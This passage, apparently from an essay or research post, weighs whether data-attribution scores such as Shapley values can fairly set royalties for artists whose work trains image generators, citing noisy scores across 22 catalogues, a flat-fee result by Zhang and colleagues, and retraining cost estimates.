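At most one of the 22 catalogues had accurate enough scores for a royalty to work better than a flat fee. The two methods ranked catalogues about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. Dividing a fixed sum in proportion to the scores would remove this difference if it were the same for every artist. It wouldn't help where the methods disagreed about whether an artist's contribution was positive or negative, as they did for several catalogues.

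This is good evidence against paying royalties from these particular scores, but weaker evidence against Shapley royalties. The reference was leave-one-out, which gives little credit to artists with close substitutes, and training noise in the retrained models could make an accurate method look worse. Zhang and colleagues also prove that in their basic model, a profit-maximizing platform would choose a flat fee even if attribution were perfect, because royalties make artists' income less predictable and the platform has to compensate them for that risk. So better measurement alone may not lead companies to pay artists by influence.

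The calculation also costs money. Weyl and Castro Fernandez describe, in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, the objection that working out what each piece of data is worth would use up most of its value. Whether this is true depends on the model. At the H100 price used earlier, retraining on 700 subsets of the ArtBench artists would cost about $4,300, or $17 per artist. The estimate for a generator near the frontier is $228 million.
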